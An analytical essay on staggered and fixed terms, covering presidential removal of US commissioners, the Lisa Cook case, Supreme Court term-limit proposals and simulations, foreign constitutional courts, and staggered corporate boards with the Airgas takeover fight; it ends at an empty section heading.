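Presidents gained majorities quickly, which weakens Roberts's argument in this case. Voters who wanted a different competition policy in 2024 would have had a Republican majority as soon as the Senate confirmed one commissioner. The dismissals removed the minority, whose members could see the commission's internal papers, vote against its decisions and explain in public what they thought was wrong. Losing them does not obviously help voters decide whom to blame. Roberts's argument is stronger when senators refuse to confirm anyone, since a president may then be responsible for an agency that the other party's appointees still run.

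But if a commission's majority followed each new president anyway, the law may not have protected much independence. Sotomayor's best answer is that a commissioner with a secure term can go along with a president's general priorities and still refuse to pursue a particular company just because the president dislikes its owner. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, similarly warned that a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face several others, now that they all answer to the president. He wanted Congress and the courts to take back the powers that Congress had given these agencies.

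After *Slaughter*, a commissioner's term still sets the date by which the president must nominate someone again, but it no longer guarantees that the member will serve until then. The president also still needs the Senate's consent to fill a seat, so dismissals can produce an immediate majority only if some sitting members are acceptable to the president. A Democrat who took office facing a commission of two Republicans could dismiss both on the first day, but the commission would then have no members until the Senate confirmed someone.

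Sotomayor expects the ruling to reach dozens of agencies, including those that regulate nuclear power, energy markets and dangerous products. Some commissions never had written protection from removal. Gorsuch notes that the laws creating the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission do not mention for-cause removal, yet presidents had generally treated their members as protected, and their staggered terms worked because of that convention.

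A president who dislikes abrupt change could still let commissioners finish their terms, and experience would then pass from old members to new ones as before. But each member would know that the president could dismiss them at any time, and this may influence their votes even if no one is dismissed.

### Why Lisa Cook kept her seat

The justices decided a second dismissal case on the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve Board, the first such attempt in the institution's 111 years. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence to get better mortgage terms in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump called for her resignation on social media and sent her a letter of dismissal five days later.

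Cook's seat was unusually valuable because it would have given Trump a fourth appointee on the board. Two were already serving, and he was about to fill the seat that Adriana Kugler had left. Cook's successor could also have served for more than twelve years, because her term runs to 2038. The rule that a replacement serves only the rest of the unexpired term offers little protection when that term has only just begun.

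In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, or that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would justify removal. Roberts replied that either rule would let a president dismiss governors at will. A president could then use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would bear that in mind when they voted.

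The Supreme Court set a "substantial threshold" for "cause" but did not fully define the term. The threshold depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges should ask whether the charge shows the governor is unfit for the post or the president merely wants a more agreeable replacement. Cook won on the narrower ground that a governor with a fixed term is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, none of which Trump's post had provided. Written submissions would be enough.

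The two rulings are hard to reconcile. Roberts justified the exception for the Federal Reserve on historical grounds. Congress had placed the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, largely beyond the president's control, because people would distrust a currency that politicians could manipulate. Clarence Thomas answered in dissent that the modern Federal Reserve has much greater powers than those banks had. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the new general rule, and notes that Amy Coney Barrett, another dissenter, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

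The argument from accountability would, if anything, apply more strongly to the Federal Reserve, where a new president has taken more than three years on average to seat four appointees. The case for protecting the Fed has to be that this delay is useful. Politicians may gain from low interest rates before an election and leave the resulting inflation to their successors, and long terms make it harder for them to secure those low rates. The same reasoning could justify some delay at other agencies, such as a nuclear safety regulator, but the majority in *Slaughter* did not weigh the benefits of independence agency by agency.

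*Cook* also did not settle whether Cook can keep her seat. The Supreme Court made no finding about the mortgages, and Trump may try again to remove her after giving her a chance to respond. The lower courts would then have to decide whether conduct from before her appointment is serious enough, and relevant enough to her work, to justify removal. A low standard would give future presidents a reason to search the private records of the governors with the most time left in their terms.

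## Eighteen-year terms for Supreme Court justices

Presidents cannot dismiss Supreme Court justices. The Constitution lets federal judges serve "during good Behaviour", which in practice means until they die, retire or are convicted in an impeachment trial. Their tenure is therefore very secure, but vacancies arise at irregular intervals. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in his four-year term, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first.

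Under the best-known reform proposals, justices would serve staggered eighteen-year terms, with one seat opening every odd-numbered year. Other bodies use staggering mostly to slow change, but the aim here is at least as much to make change regular. *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* (Chilton, Epps and colleagues, 2021) counts 40 appointments between 1937 and 2020, or one every 2.1 years, so the proposals would hardly alter the long-run pace. But the spacing has been very uneven, and recent justices have stayed longer. From 1969 to 2021, presidents made only 19 appointments. Republicans made 15 of them, though they held the White House for only 32 of those 52 years.

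The timing of vacancies can affect the Court's makeup more than election results do. Republican presidents chose six of the nine justices sitting in 2026, but they would have chosen only three if presidents had filled one seat in each odd-numbered year from 2009 to 2025.

Some of this is luck, and some is timed retirement. Every justice who retired voluntarily between 2003 and 2021 left when a like-minded successor was likely. The pattern is much weaker over a longer period. Between 1937 and 2020, 17 of the 29 justices who retired (59 per cent) did so under a president from their own side. Six of the ten who died in office also died under a president from their own side, though they presumably did not choose the date.

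Samuel Alito, a 76-year-old conservative, has not followed the recent pattern. In October 2026 he said he would stay for the Court's current term, according to Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026). Michael Fragoso, a former Republican Senate lawyer, said that a justice who took the politics seriously would have left the year before, when Republicans, who have since lost the Senate, could easily have confirmed a conservative.

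### Replaying eighty years of appointments

To find out what fixed terms would change, Chilton and colleagues simulated five plans using American history. They started each plan in every year from 1937 through 1970 and ran each version for fifty years, using the actual presidents and Senate majorities. Justices already on the Court left when they did in reality, unless the plan removed them sooner.

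Each new justice was simulated and joined the Court at 55. Every year, the computer drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each one. If the number was lower than the death rate for federal judges of that age and period, the justice died and the plan's rules determined the replacement. The researchers repeated this many times. They assumed that justices share the leanings of the president who appointed them.

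The plans differ most in how they treat the justices who are already there.

| Plan | Sitting justices | If a new justice leaves early | Average years until every justice has an eighteen-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UVA Plan | Leave one at a time, longest-serving first | A temporary justice serves the unexpired term | 10.6 |
| Khanna bill | Stay for life, so the Court grows for a while | A former justice returns | 34.6 |
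| Justices on Deck | Stay for life, while new justices wait for a place | A former justice returns | 34.6 |
| Renewal Act | Stay for life, and the schedule starts when the last one leaves | The president makes the next scheduled appointment early | 45.4 |
| Northwestern Plan | Stay for life, and successors take slots in an eighteen-year cycle | A temporary justice serves the unexpired term | 52.4 |

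The UVA Plan takes at most 16 years to become fully effective, because the ninth appointment comes 16 years after the first. Deaths among the sitting justices usually shorten this period. The article gives the average as 13 years in one place and 16 in another. The Northwestern Plan took as long as 69 years in some runs.

The main result of Chilton and colleagues concerns extreme imbalance, which they define as presidents of one party having appointed at least three quarters of the justices. On a full Court that means seven of nine, so the six-to-three Court of 2026 does not qualify. The Court was extremely imbalanced in 59.5 per cent of the years from 1937 to 2020. Under the five plans, the median share of such years ranged from 27.5 per cent for the Khanna bill to 41.2 per cent for Justices on Deck. They summarise this as a fall of almost half, but the fall ranges from a bit under a third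 to a bit over a half, depending on the plan.

Fixed terms do not rule out extreme imbalance, because a party that holds the White House for about 14 years out of 18 will fill seven of the nine seats. With one appointment every odd-numbered year, Republican appointees would have held seven seats from 1985 to 1993.

Two assumptions may make the plans look better than they would be in practice. The simulation fills every vacancy as the plan prescribes, so the Senate never leaves a seat empty. It also has new justices leave early only if they die, so none can time a retirement to favor a president. The second assumption is fairly safe where a successor serves only the unexpired term or a former justice fills in, because retiring early then gives a friendly president little or nothing. It is less safe for the Renewal Act, under which an early departure gives the current president an appointment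 that a later one would have made. The researchers also assume that elections would have gone the same way with a different Court, which they admit is unlikely to be strictly true.

Regular openings might not make confirmations less bitter. Advocates often say they would, because the losing side would soon get another chance. But a more balanced Court is more often closely divided, and in the simulation about 62 per cent of departures came when the Court stood at five to four. In 42 per cent of cases the departing justice belonged to the majority of five, so the replacement could change control. Senators may be calmer knowing that another seat opens in two years, but that seat could easily be decisive too.

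The same figures imply that justices' last years in office matter more. A justice with a fixed leaving date might vote with a future employer in mind, and would often hold a deciding vote. Chilton and colleagues suggest barring former justices from some jobs, or paying them well to stay on as senior judges. They doubt that the problem is large, since former justices would have plenty of job offers however they had voted. They also point out that nearly every American state sets a term or age limit for its top judges, with little evidence of harm.

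### Would the law change more often?

Critics worry that a Court with regular turnover would keep reversing itself. Sundby and Sherry (2019), in *Term Limits and Turmoil*, tested this on *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. They imagined that a new justice replaced the longest-serving one every two years from 1975, and that each new Court voted on whether to keep *Roe* or, if an earlier Court had overturned it, whether to bring it back.

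Each justice had a fixed probability of supporting *Roe*, which depended on which parties held the presidency and the Senate when the justice was appointed. Seven versions of the model varied how loyal justices were to their president's party, how much they deferred to precedent, and how far the Senate could moderate the president's choice. In the middle version, a justice chosen by a Democratic president and confirmed by a Democratic Senate had a 75 per cent chance of supporting *Roe*, or 85 per cent if Democrats held at least 60 seats. A Republican president's choice had a 25 per cent chance with a Republican Senate and a 35 per cent chance with a Democratic one. The model simulated each vote 10,000 times.

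If justices had given no weight to precedent, *Roe* would have changed status three times. In the middle version, the Court would probably have overturned it in 1987, restored it in 2009 and overturned it again in 2017. Greater party loyalty made the reversals more abrupt but not more frequent, with the chance of overturning *Roe* rising from 14 to 62 per cent between 1983 and 1985. If justices had been five percentage points less likely to vote against the current precedent, the Court would have overturned *Roe* once and never restored it. If they had been fifteen points less likely, *Roe* would have survived throughout.

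Sundby and Sherry chose these probabilities themselves and did not run the model on the actual Court. The model fits that Court badly in at least one important year, 1992, when Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices. With the middle version's probabilities, those nine would have had about a three-in-four chance of overturning *Roe*. Instead, they upheld its core 5–4 in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, and all five justices in the majority were Republican appointees.

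Justices have become more predictable since then. Sundby and Sherry note that from 2010 the Court's ideological ranking matched the parties exactly, which it had almost never done before, and they think the version of their model with high loyalty and no deference to precedent fits best. But the Court also overruled *Roe* under life tenure, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, three years after their study. That was one reversal in 49 years. The model also predicts one reversal under term limits if justices defer to precedent a little, but about three decades earlier.

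Chilton and colleagues' count of changes in control is a partial reply to the critics. The Court's majority actually switched between the parties' appointees 0.9 times every twenty years. It would have switched less often under four of the plans, but those are the four that let sitting justices stay for life, so they would be only partly in force for decades. Under the UVA Plan, it would have switched 1.6 times. The three reversals of *Roe* in 46 years come to 1.3 every twenty years, so the two studies roughly agree about how often control would change. Neither shows how often a new majority would overturn what the old one had decided.

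Defenders can also say that they want some of this movement. Erwin Chemerinsky, a law professor whose proposal Sundby and Sherry used, thinks that long tenures preserve political choices from decades earlier. If the Court is to follow elections more closely, it has to change direction when voters do. Strong respect for precedent would make the law more stable but would also undo part of the reform. In the version where *Roe* never fell, for example, Republican presidents had made 13 of the 23 appointments.

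### When the Senate refuses to vote

Staggered terms would open seats on a schedule, but the Senate could still refuse to fill them. After Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, the Republican Senate refused to consider Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee, and Trump filled the seat the next year. In the count above, one of the six seats that Democrats would have filled by 2026 would have opened in 2015, just after Republicans took the Senate. If Republicans had held it open for Trump, the Court would now be divided five to four.

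Chilton and colleagues report that between 62 and 75 per cent of vacancies, depending on the plan, arose when the president's opponents controlled the Senate. That seems too high, because opponents held the Senate at the start of 16 of the 42 odd-numbered years from 1937 to 2019, or 38 per cent. Even at that rate, a president would quite often need the other party's consent to fill a seat.

Under the present system, Democrats may soon have to decide whether to hold a Supreme Court seat open. Phil Brest, who worked on judicial nominations in the Biden White House, told Roll Call that a Democratic Senate would of course hold a vacancy open until the 2028 election. Fragoso, who once worked for the Republican leader behind the Garland blockade, thought it would be much harder to do this for a year and a half than for the months Republicans had managed. If both parties adopt the practice, presidents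 will fill seats only when their own party holds the Senate, and the number each appoints will again depend on luck.

Reformers have suggested several ways to deal with a Senate that blocks nominees. The Khanna bill would seat a nominee automatically if the Senate did not act within 120 days, though senators could still vote the nominee down. Chilton and colleagues propose that presidents name backups when they make their first appointment, and that a backup take the second seat if the Senate blocks the nominee for it. The backups would not help a president who cannot get the first nominee confirmed. Chilton and colleagues also consider taking an appointment away from the next president from the obstructing party. The law professor Steven Calabresi would confine the president and senators together, with their pay frozen, until they agreed.

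In July 2026, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the year's main bill in the Senate, the *Supreme Court Biennial Appointments and Term Limits Act of 2026*. The president would appoint a justice in the first and third years of each presidential term, and only the nine most recently appointed justices would hear appeals, which make up nearly all of the Court's work. When a new justice arrived, the longest-serving of the nine would therefore stop hearing appeals. This should happen after eighteen years, but might not.

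This changes what senators gain by refusing to vote, because the longest-serving of the nine justices stays on and no seat falls empty. The bill also has no provision for passing a missed appointment to the next president. A hostile Senate would have less reason to save a seat for its own candidate but a new reason to keep an old ally in place. If senators reject a nominee, the president has 120 days to appoint someone else, but the bill sets no deadline for the Senate to vote. A majority could presumably drop such a deadline anyway, since the bill recognises the Senate's right to change its own rules at any time.

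### Fixed terms in Germany and France

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has sixteen judges, who serve a single twelve-year term and must retire at 68. Each chamber of parliament elects half of them by a two-thirds majority. Each new judge gets a full term, so the expiry dates follow no fixed pattern. The two-thirds rule limits the governing party more than the timing of vacancies does, because the party normally has to find candidates whom some of its opponents can accept.

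The same rule makes deadlock possible. In July 2025 the Bundestag, the lower chamber, called off the election of three judges after conservative members turned against one of the candidates, the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. She withdrew, and the chamber elected three judges in September. The Court kept working because German judges stay until a successor takes over. For longer deadlocks, a constitutional amendment of December 2024 allows the other chamber to fill a seat when the responsible one fails to. The United States has no equally obvious body to fill a seat when the Senate fails to act.

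The French Constitutional Council is closer to the American proposals. It has nine appointed members with single nine-year terms, and three seats open every three years. The president of the republic and the presidents of the two parliamentary chambers each fill one. No appointer normally has more than three appointees on the council at once, however long they stay in power. France can therefore use terms half as long as those in the American proposals without letting one person appoint a majority.

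France also handles inaction differently. An appointment goes ahead unless three fifths of the votes in the relevant parliamentary committees are against it. In February 2025, Richard Ferrand, a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron, became president of the Council although most of the committee members who voted opposed him. They were one vote short of the three fifths needed to block him. A rule like this stops legislators from blocking an appointment by failing to act, but also makes it much easier to appoint a political friend.

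Neither court shows whether fixed terms distort a judge's final years. Chilton and colleagues cite a study which found that judges on Italy's constitutional court, who serve nine-year terms, put more effort into cases likely to help their reputations. But the study did not establish that the fixed term caused this, and judges with life tenure care about their reputations too.

### A statute or an amendment

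The usual view is that "good Behaviour" guarantees justices their office for life, so only a constitutional amendment could limit their terms. An amendment needs the support of two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states. Supporters of a statute reply that a justice can keep the office for life while the duties change. *Constitutional Analysis of Proposals for Statutory Supreme Court Term Limits*, written by Chacha, Bannon and Spaulding in July 2026 for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for term limits, makes this case. After eighteen years, a justice would keep the title and salary but sit on lower courts, or fill in when a colleague could not hear a case. Retired justices can already sit on lower courts, and Congress has changed the size of the Supreme Court six times. More than 60 constitutional scholars and retired judges agree that a statute would be enough.

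Whitehouse's bill relies mainly on another clause, which gives the Court its power to hear appeals "under such Regulations as the Congress shall make". Senator Whitehouse's office explains in *Whitehouse, Booker, Blumenthal, Padilla Reintroduce Supreme Court Term Limits Bill* (2026) that senior justices would still hear the few cases that start in the Supreme Court, such as disputes between states.

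Opponents such as First Liberty Institute, in *Term Limits for Supreme Court Justices are Unconstitutional* (2026), say that this defies the letter and spirit of the Constitution. The hardest question for supporters is what would limit such a power. If Congress can take away most of a justice's work after eighteen years, it is not obvious why it could not do so after five, or whenever a new majority disliked the Court's decisions. A statute is also easy to repeal, so a party could restore life tenure once its own appointees were in place. The justices themselves would probably decide whether the law was valid. One of them, Sonia Sotomayor, said in November 2026, after 17 years on the Court, that she would not be unhappy with term limits, as Turley reports in *I Wouldn't Be Unhappy* (2026).

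Term limits for justices have much more support among the public than in Congress. In a Marquette Law School poll of 2026, cited by Chacha and colleagues, 87 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans favoured them. But all eleven senators behind Whitehouse's bill are Democrats, and it went to the Judiciary Committee of a Republican Senate. The November elections improved the bill's chances somewhat, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and Whitehouse is next in line to lead his party on that committee. Democrats will still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, however, and Trump could veto the bill.

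The bill would take effect at the start of the first full presidential term after it became law. *Supreme Court Term Limits Cannot Substitute for Court Expansion*, by Supreme 13, a group that wants thirteen justices instead, gives the date as 2033, presumably because no president is likely to sign the bill before 2029. If today's justices were all still serving then, the first two to stop hearing appeals would be Clarence Thomas and John Roberts, both Republican appointees. So a Democrat elected in 2032 could turn a six-to-three Republican majority into a five-to-four Democratic one by 2035.

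Johnny Olszewski, a Democratic congressman from Maryland, has proposed a faster plan. Yemi's *Three Supreme Court Justices could be forced out at once under plan* describes it as a constitutional amendment that would make justices retire after eighteen years. Truthout's *House Democrat Introduces Bill to End Lifetime Supreme Court Tenures* describes it as an ordinary bill with transitional rules. Without such rules, Thomas, Roberts and Alito would all have to leave at once, and one president would fill a third of the Court.

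Republicans have little reason to support either plan while their appointees hold the majority. Letting sitting justices stay for life might win over some Republicans. However, Chilton and colleagues quote the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who argues that a reform that starts late looks impartial and placates opponents but gives nobody an immediate reason to fight for it.

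## Staggered company boards and the cost of slow replacement

Company boards allow a better comparison than the Supreme Court, which cannot be observed over the same fifty years under both life tenure and fixed terms. Many companies have adopted or dropped staggered terms, and their share prices show how investors responded. In 1998, 58 per cent of a large sample of major American companies had staggered boards, according to *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002). Many have since dropped them. About half of American public companies are incorporated in Delaware. Among those in the Fortune 500, 89 still had staggered boards and 99 had abandoned them in the previous decade, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc.* (Ridgely, 2010).

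Companies that adopt a staggered board usually say they want continuity. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that continuity requires a binding rule. Unless the company is taken over, boards rarely replace more than a third of their directors in one year, and a board worried about continuity could routinely renominate most of its members. Staggering matters most in a hostile takeover, when a buyer pursues the company over the directors' objections. Evidence from companies is therefore mainly about what happens when staggering slows an attempt to replace the whole board.

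### How three classes hold off a majority

A company with nine directors might divide them into three classes. Each class serves for three years, and shareholders elect one class at each annual meeting. A buyer who owns most of the shares can win all three seats at the next meeting, but the other six directors stay and can outvote the newcomers. The buyer has to win three more seats a year later to control the board.

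A staggered board alone was a weak defence against a takeover. Directors who faced a majority owner knew they would lose control at the second annual meeting, and legal scholars expected them to resign before then. Staggering became a much stronger defence once companies combined it with a poison pill, a plan that lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a discount if anyone acquires more than a set percentage without the board's consent. Buyers stay below that limit because the new shares would heavily dilute their stake.

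With a pill in place, a buyer cannot get a majority of the shares, even if most shareholders want to sell. It has to persuade them to elect directors who will withdraw the pill. In 1995 the software company Lotus agreed to a takeover by IBM in less than a week, because Lotus's shareholders could replace all six directors at any time. If the board is divided into three classes, winning one election gives the buyer only a third of the seats, and the remaining directors can keep the pill for another year.

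U.S. Surgical offered $18 a share for Circon, a maker of medical devices, in August 1996 and won two seats on Circon's board in October 1997. Before it could win more, another company bought U.S. Surgical and dropped the bid. Circon later sold itself to a different buyer for 17 per cent less.

This defence fails if shareholders can replace or outnumber the directors without waiting for their terms to end. If shareholders may dismiss directors without giving a reason, a buyer can ask them to remove all nine and elect replacements. If they may enlarge the board, the buyer does not need to remove anybody. Once it has won three of nine seats, shareholders could add four more and fill them with its nominees, giving it seven of thirteen. If the classes are set out only in the company's bylaws, shareholders can usually abolish them without the directors' agreement. Bebchuk and colleagues call a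 staggered board effective if its classes are set out in the company's charter, directors can be removed only for cause, and shareholders cannot add seats and fill them.

The table compares how long a determined buyer with the shareholders' support has to wait under different rules. It assumes the buyer can appear at any time of year.

| How directors are elected | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
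|---|---|---|---|
| All every year | 0 | 1 year | 6 months |
| All every two years | 0 | 2 years | 1 year |
| All every three years | 0 | 3 years | 18 months |
| A third every year | 1 year | 2 years | 18 months |

Three-year concurrent terms delay a buyer as long on average as three staggered classes, but a buyer who arrives shortly before the election hardly has to wait. Staggering eliminates both these short waits and the very long ones. Bebchuk and colleagues think losing the short waits hurts buyers much more than losing the long ones helps them, since few will wait even eighteen months.

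The buyer also has to win two elections, which creates a separate problem. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share today and in a year will be worth either $130 or $70, with equal probability. It will be worth 20 per cent more to the buyer, either $156 or $84, because the buyer would manage it better. If there is a single election in a year's time, the buyer can wait to learn the company's value and then offer a price that benefits both sides.

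With two elections, the buyer needs votes now, and shareholders are unlikely to support its candidates unless it makes a firm offer and keeps it open until the second vote. Suppose the company is worth $100 today, is equally likely to be worth $130 or $70 by the second vote, and would be worth 20 per cent more under the buyer. If the buyer offers $110, shareholders will refuse if the company is worth $130 and accept if it is worth $70, so the buyer will pay $110 for something worth $84 to it. An offer of $130 would succeed either way, but the company is worth only $120 to the buyer on average. An offer below $84 could never lose money, but shareholders would not vote for it while the company is worth $100. In this example, only a buyer who could raise the company's value by more than 30 per cent could afford an offer that works.

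### Airgas

In October 2009, Air Products, a large producer of industrial gases, privately offered $60 a share for Airgas, which sells gases in cylinders. Airgas refused, and Air Products made a public offer the following February. Airgas had nine directors in three classes and a poison pill that limited any bidder's stake to 15 per cent.

At the annual meeting in September 2010, shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates. Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive, lost his seat, but eight days later the board created a tenth seat and gave it to him. Shareholders would have needed the votes of 67 per cent of all shares to change the bylaw on the board's size and terms.

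Air Products also tried to shorten the wait. Its proposal to hold the next annual meeting in January 2011, four months after the last one, won 51.8 per cent of the votes cast. Winning three more seats at that meeting would have given it six of the ten, CHEManager (2010) reported. Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the plan in October, but the state's supreme court struck it down in November. Ridgely reasoned that cutting eight months from the directors' three-year terms amounted to dismissing them. The charter required the votes of 67 per cent of all shares to dismiss directors without cause, and only 45.8 per cent had backed the January meeting.

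That dismissal rule means Airgas's board was not fully "effective" in Bebchuk's sense. But to use it, Air Products would have needed about 85 per cent of the other votes cast, because the directors owned about 11 per cent of the shares and some shareholders never vote.

In December 2010 Air Products raised its offer to $70 a share, called it final, and asked the Court of Chancery to remove the pill. The judge refused in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* (Chandler, 2011). He thought the shareholders had all the information they needed and the pill had served its purpose, but he had to follow the state's supreme court, which had held that a staggered board and a pill together only delay a buyer. He added that he knew of no buyer who had ever won two successive elections to get rid of a pill.

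By then Air Products' own three nominees had sided with the rest of the board, and one of them told the other directors, "We have to protect the pill." The nominees had insisted on hiring their own advisers, who examined the company's plans, and had agreed that Airgas was worth at least $78 a share in a sale.

Air Products withdrew its bid. In November 2015 Air Liquide, a French company, agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, about twice the price the board had refused. The American stock market had risen by about half by then, so shareholders who stayed did better than the market. But people remember Airgas partly because its directors turned out to be right, which makes it a poor guide to how such refusals usually end.

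### What happens to companies that say no

Bebchuk and colleagues studied all 92 hostile bids for American companies that began and ended between 1996 and 2000. Forty-five of the targets had effective staggered boards, and no buyer took control of any of these by winning two elections. After nine months, 60 per cent of the companies with effective staggered boards were still independent, compared with 34 per cent of the others. After thirty months, the figures were 47 and 23 per cent. Staggered boards that a buyer could get around made no significant difference.

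Over nine months, shareholders earned 18 per cent if the company remained independent and 55 per cent if somebody bought it. Premiums in successful bids were only slightly higher for companies with staggered boards, at 54 per cent against 50, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This gives little support to the argument, sometimes made by directors, that a staggered board lets them bargain for a higher price. After allowing for other features of the bids, Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that an effective staggered board cost a target's shareholders between 8 and 10 per cent.

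The effect of staggered boards on which companies stay independent is well supported, but the estimate of the cost is less certain. In a direct test of whether effective staggered boards lowered returns, the estimated effect was 8 percentage points with a standard error of 10, which is not statistically significant. The comparison may also exaggerate the cost of refusing a bid, since some buyers withdraw after learning something bad about the company.

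Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to companies that receive a hostile bid. There were about 18 such bids a year, and the sample of large companies alone included more than 2,400, so fewer than one company in a hundred would receive a bid in a given year. A 9 per cent loss at that rate comes to less than 0.1 per cent of an average company's value per year. If staggered boards do serious harm to ordinary companies, most of it must come from managers who work less hard or waste money because they feel safe.

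### Does staggering lower a company's value?

Bebchuk and Cohen (2005), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, looked for this wider harm using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. The ratio is higher when investors think the company uses its assets well. Companies with staggered boards had a significantly lower Q. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research describes the effect as several times larger than that of some two dozen other rules that protect managers. The association was stronger when the charter established the staggered board than when the bylaws did. Continuity should be much the same in both cases, which suggests that protection from shareholders is the cause.

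But weak companies may be more likely to stagger their boards, because a low share price attracts takeover bids. Suppose there are 100 strong companies with a Q of 1.5 and 100 weak ones with a Q of 1.0, and that 40 of the strong and 70 of the weak have staggered boards. The average Q is then 1.18 with staggering and 1.33 without, even though staggering has no effect on any company's Q. If staggering raised the Q of each company that used it by 0.05, those companies would still have a lower average than the rest.

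Bebchuk and Cohen reported evidence that staggered boards contribute to low company value as well as reflecting it. Bebchuk had also noted in an earlier study that most established companies decided whether to have a staggered board before 1990, when shareholders largely stopped approving new ones. A choice made in 1985 could hardly have been a response to trouble in 1998, but it could still reflect a lasting weakness, such as a declining industry.

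One way around the problem is to follow the same companies over time, as *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2016) did for 1978 to 2015. It found the opposite, that companies gained value after they adopted a staggered board and lost value after they dropped it.

This removes fixed differences between companies, but companies also choose when to adopt or drop a staggered board. Directors who expect good results may want protection before a buyer notices how cheap the shares are, and the company's value would then rise even without the staggered board. A company whose shareholders force it to drop its staggered board may already be in decline. Adoptions and removals also tend to come from different periods. Managers of large companies made 88 proposals for new staggered boards in 1986 and ten in 2000, whereas many removals came in the following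 decade.

Researchers have therefore looked for changes that companies did not choose, such as those produced by the Airgas case. In October 2010 the Court of Chancery approved the January meeting. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* explains that this ruling also weakened staggered boards at other companies, especially those that held their annual meetings late in the year. Six weeks later the supreme court restored the boards' strength. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, compared share prices around the two rulings and concluded that investors believed staggered boards lowered value. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov disputed the finding, but Cohen and Wang (2017) ran further tests and stood by it in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*.

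Such price movements show what investors believed within a few days. They cannot show whether the companies went on to do better or worse.

A Massachusetts law makes it possible to study the longer-term effects of staggered boards. In 1990, while a British company was trying to take over Norton, a manufacturer in Worcester, the state imposed staggered boards on all companies incorporated there. For most of them, the change was unrelated to their own prospects. Daines, Li and Wang (2021), in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, found that Tobin's Q, profitability, investment, research spending and the number and quality of patents all rose. The gains were concentrated in highly innovative companies, particularly those under close scrutiny from Wall Street.

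Bebchuk and colleagues had cited the same law in 2002 as evidence for their side, because Massachusetts companies lost value when it passed. One of the two papers they cited was an earlier one by Daines. Both findings could be correct. Investors may have marked the shares down at once because a takeover premium had become less likely, while the benefits of extra research took years to appear. Something else may also have lifted Massachusetts companies, since the state had many technology firms, which did very well in the 1990s. Comparing them with similar companies elsewhere helps, but evidence from one state isn't enough to decide the question.

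Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon (2017), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, argue that staggering has no significant effect on company value on average, once studies account for variables that affect both a company's value and its choice of board. They say earlier studies left these variables out. They suggest that staggering adds value at some companies and reduces it at others. Cremers, Sepe and Masconale, in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*, dispute that this settled the debate.

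The average effect seems most likely to be near zero, given how easily the estimate's sign changes with the method. But the Massachusetts result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that companies already choose the board structure that suits them. If they did, forcing the same structure on all of them should not have made them more valuable.

### Poor managers and long projects

Critics think staggered boards protect bad managers. If managers run a company badly, its shares become cheap, and somebody can profit by buying the company and replacing them. The threat of such a takeover keeps other managers alert. An effective staggered board largely removes that threat, because its directors can refuse any offer and expect to outlast the buyer.

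Defenders think the same protection lets a company keep long-term commitments. A research project may lower profits for five years before producing anything. Outsiders cannot easily tell a promising project from a waste of money, so the share price falls, and a buyer may take over and cancel the project. Managers who expect this will choose projects with quick results. Customers and suppliers face a similar risk. A manufacturer may hesitate to design its product around a part that only one company makes if new owners could soon raise the price. Cremers, Litov and Sepe call this benefit "bonding". This argument resembles the earlier one that overlapping terms help members keep promises to each other, except that here the promise is to outsiders and the danger comes from a new majority.

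On this view, part of what shareholders gain from a takeover may come from losses to people who trusted the old management. Studies of share prices count the shareholders' gain but not the other people's losses, except where those losses eventually hurt the company.

The defenders' account fits young companies that depend on research. An earlier version of *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* identifies these companies as the most likely to benefit, because their investors know much less than their managers do. The critics' account fits mature companies that outsiders can judge well and whose managers have no unfinished project to protect. By these standards, Airgas had a doubtful case for protection because it sold familiar products and Chandler thought its shareholders were well informed. Its directors may still have known something about its prospects that the market did not.

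The pattern among companies going public roughly fits this division. The proportion with staggered boards rose from 34 per cent in the early 1990s to more than 70 per cent by 2001, while shareholders of established companies were voting against new staggered boards. But founders who sell shares to the public also like job security, and Bebchuk and colleagues note that the buyers may not have understood what they were accepting.

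A staggered board that helps a young company can harm it when the company is older. A charter could deal with this by making the arrangement expire after, say, ten years unless shareholders vote to keep it.

### From companies to public bodies

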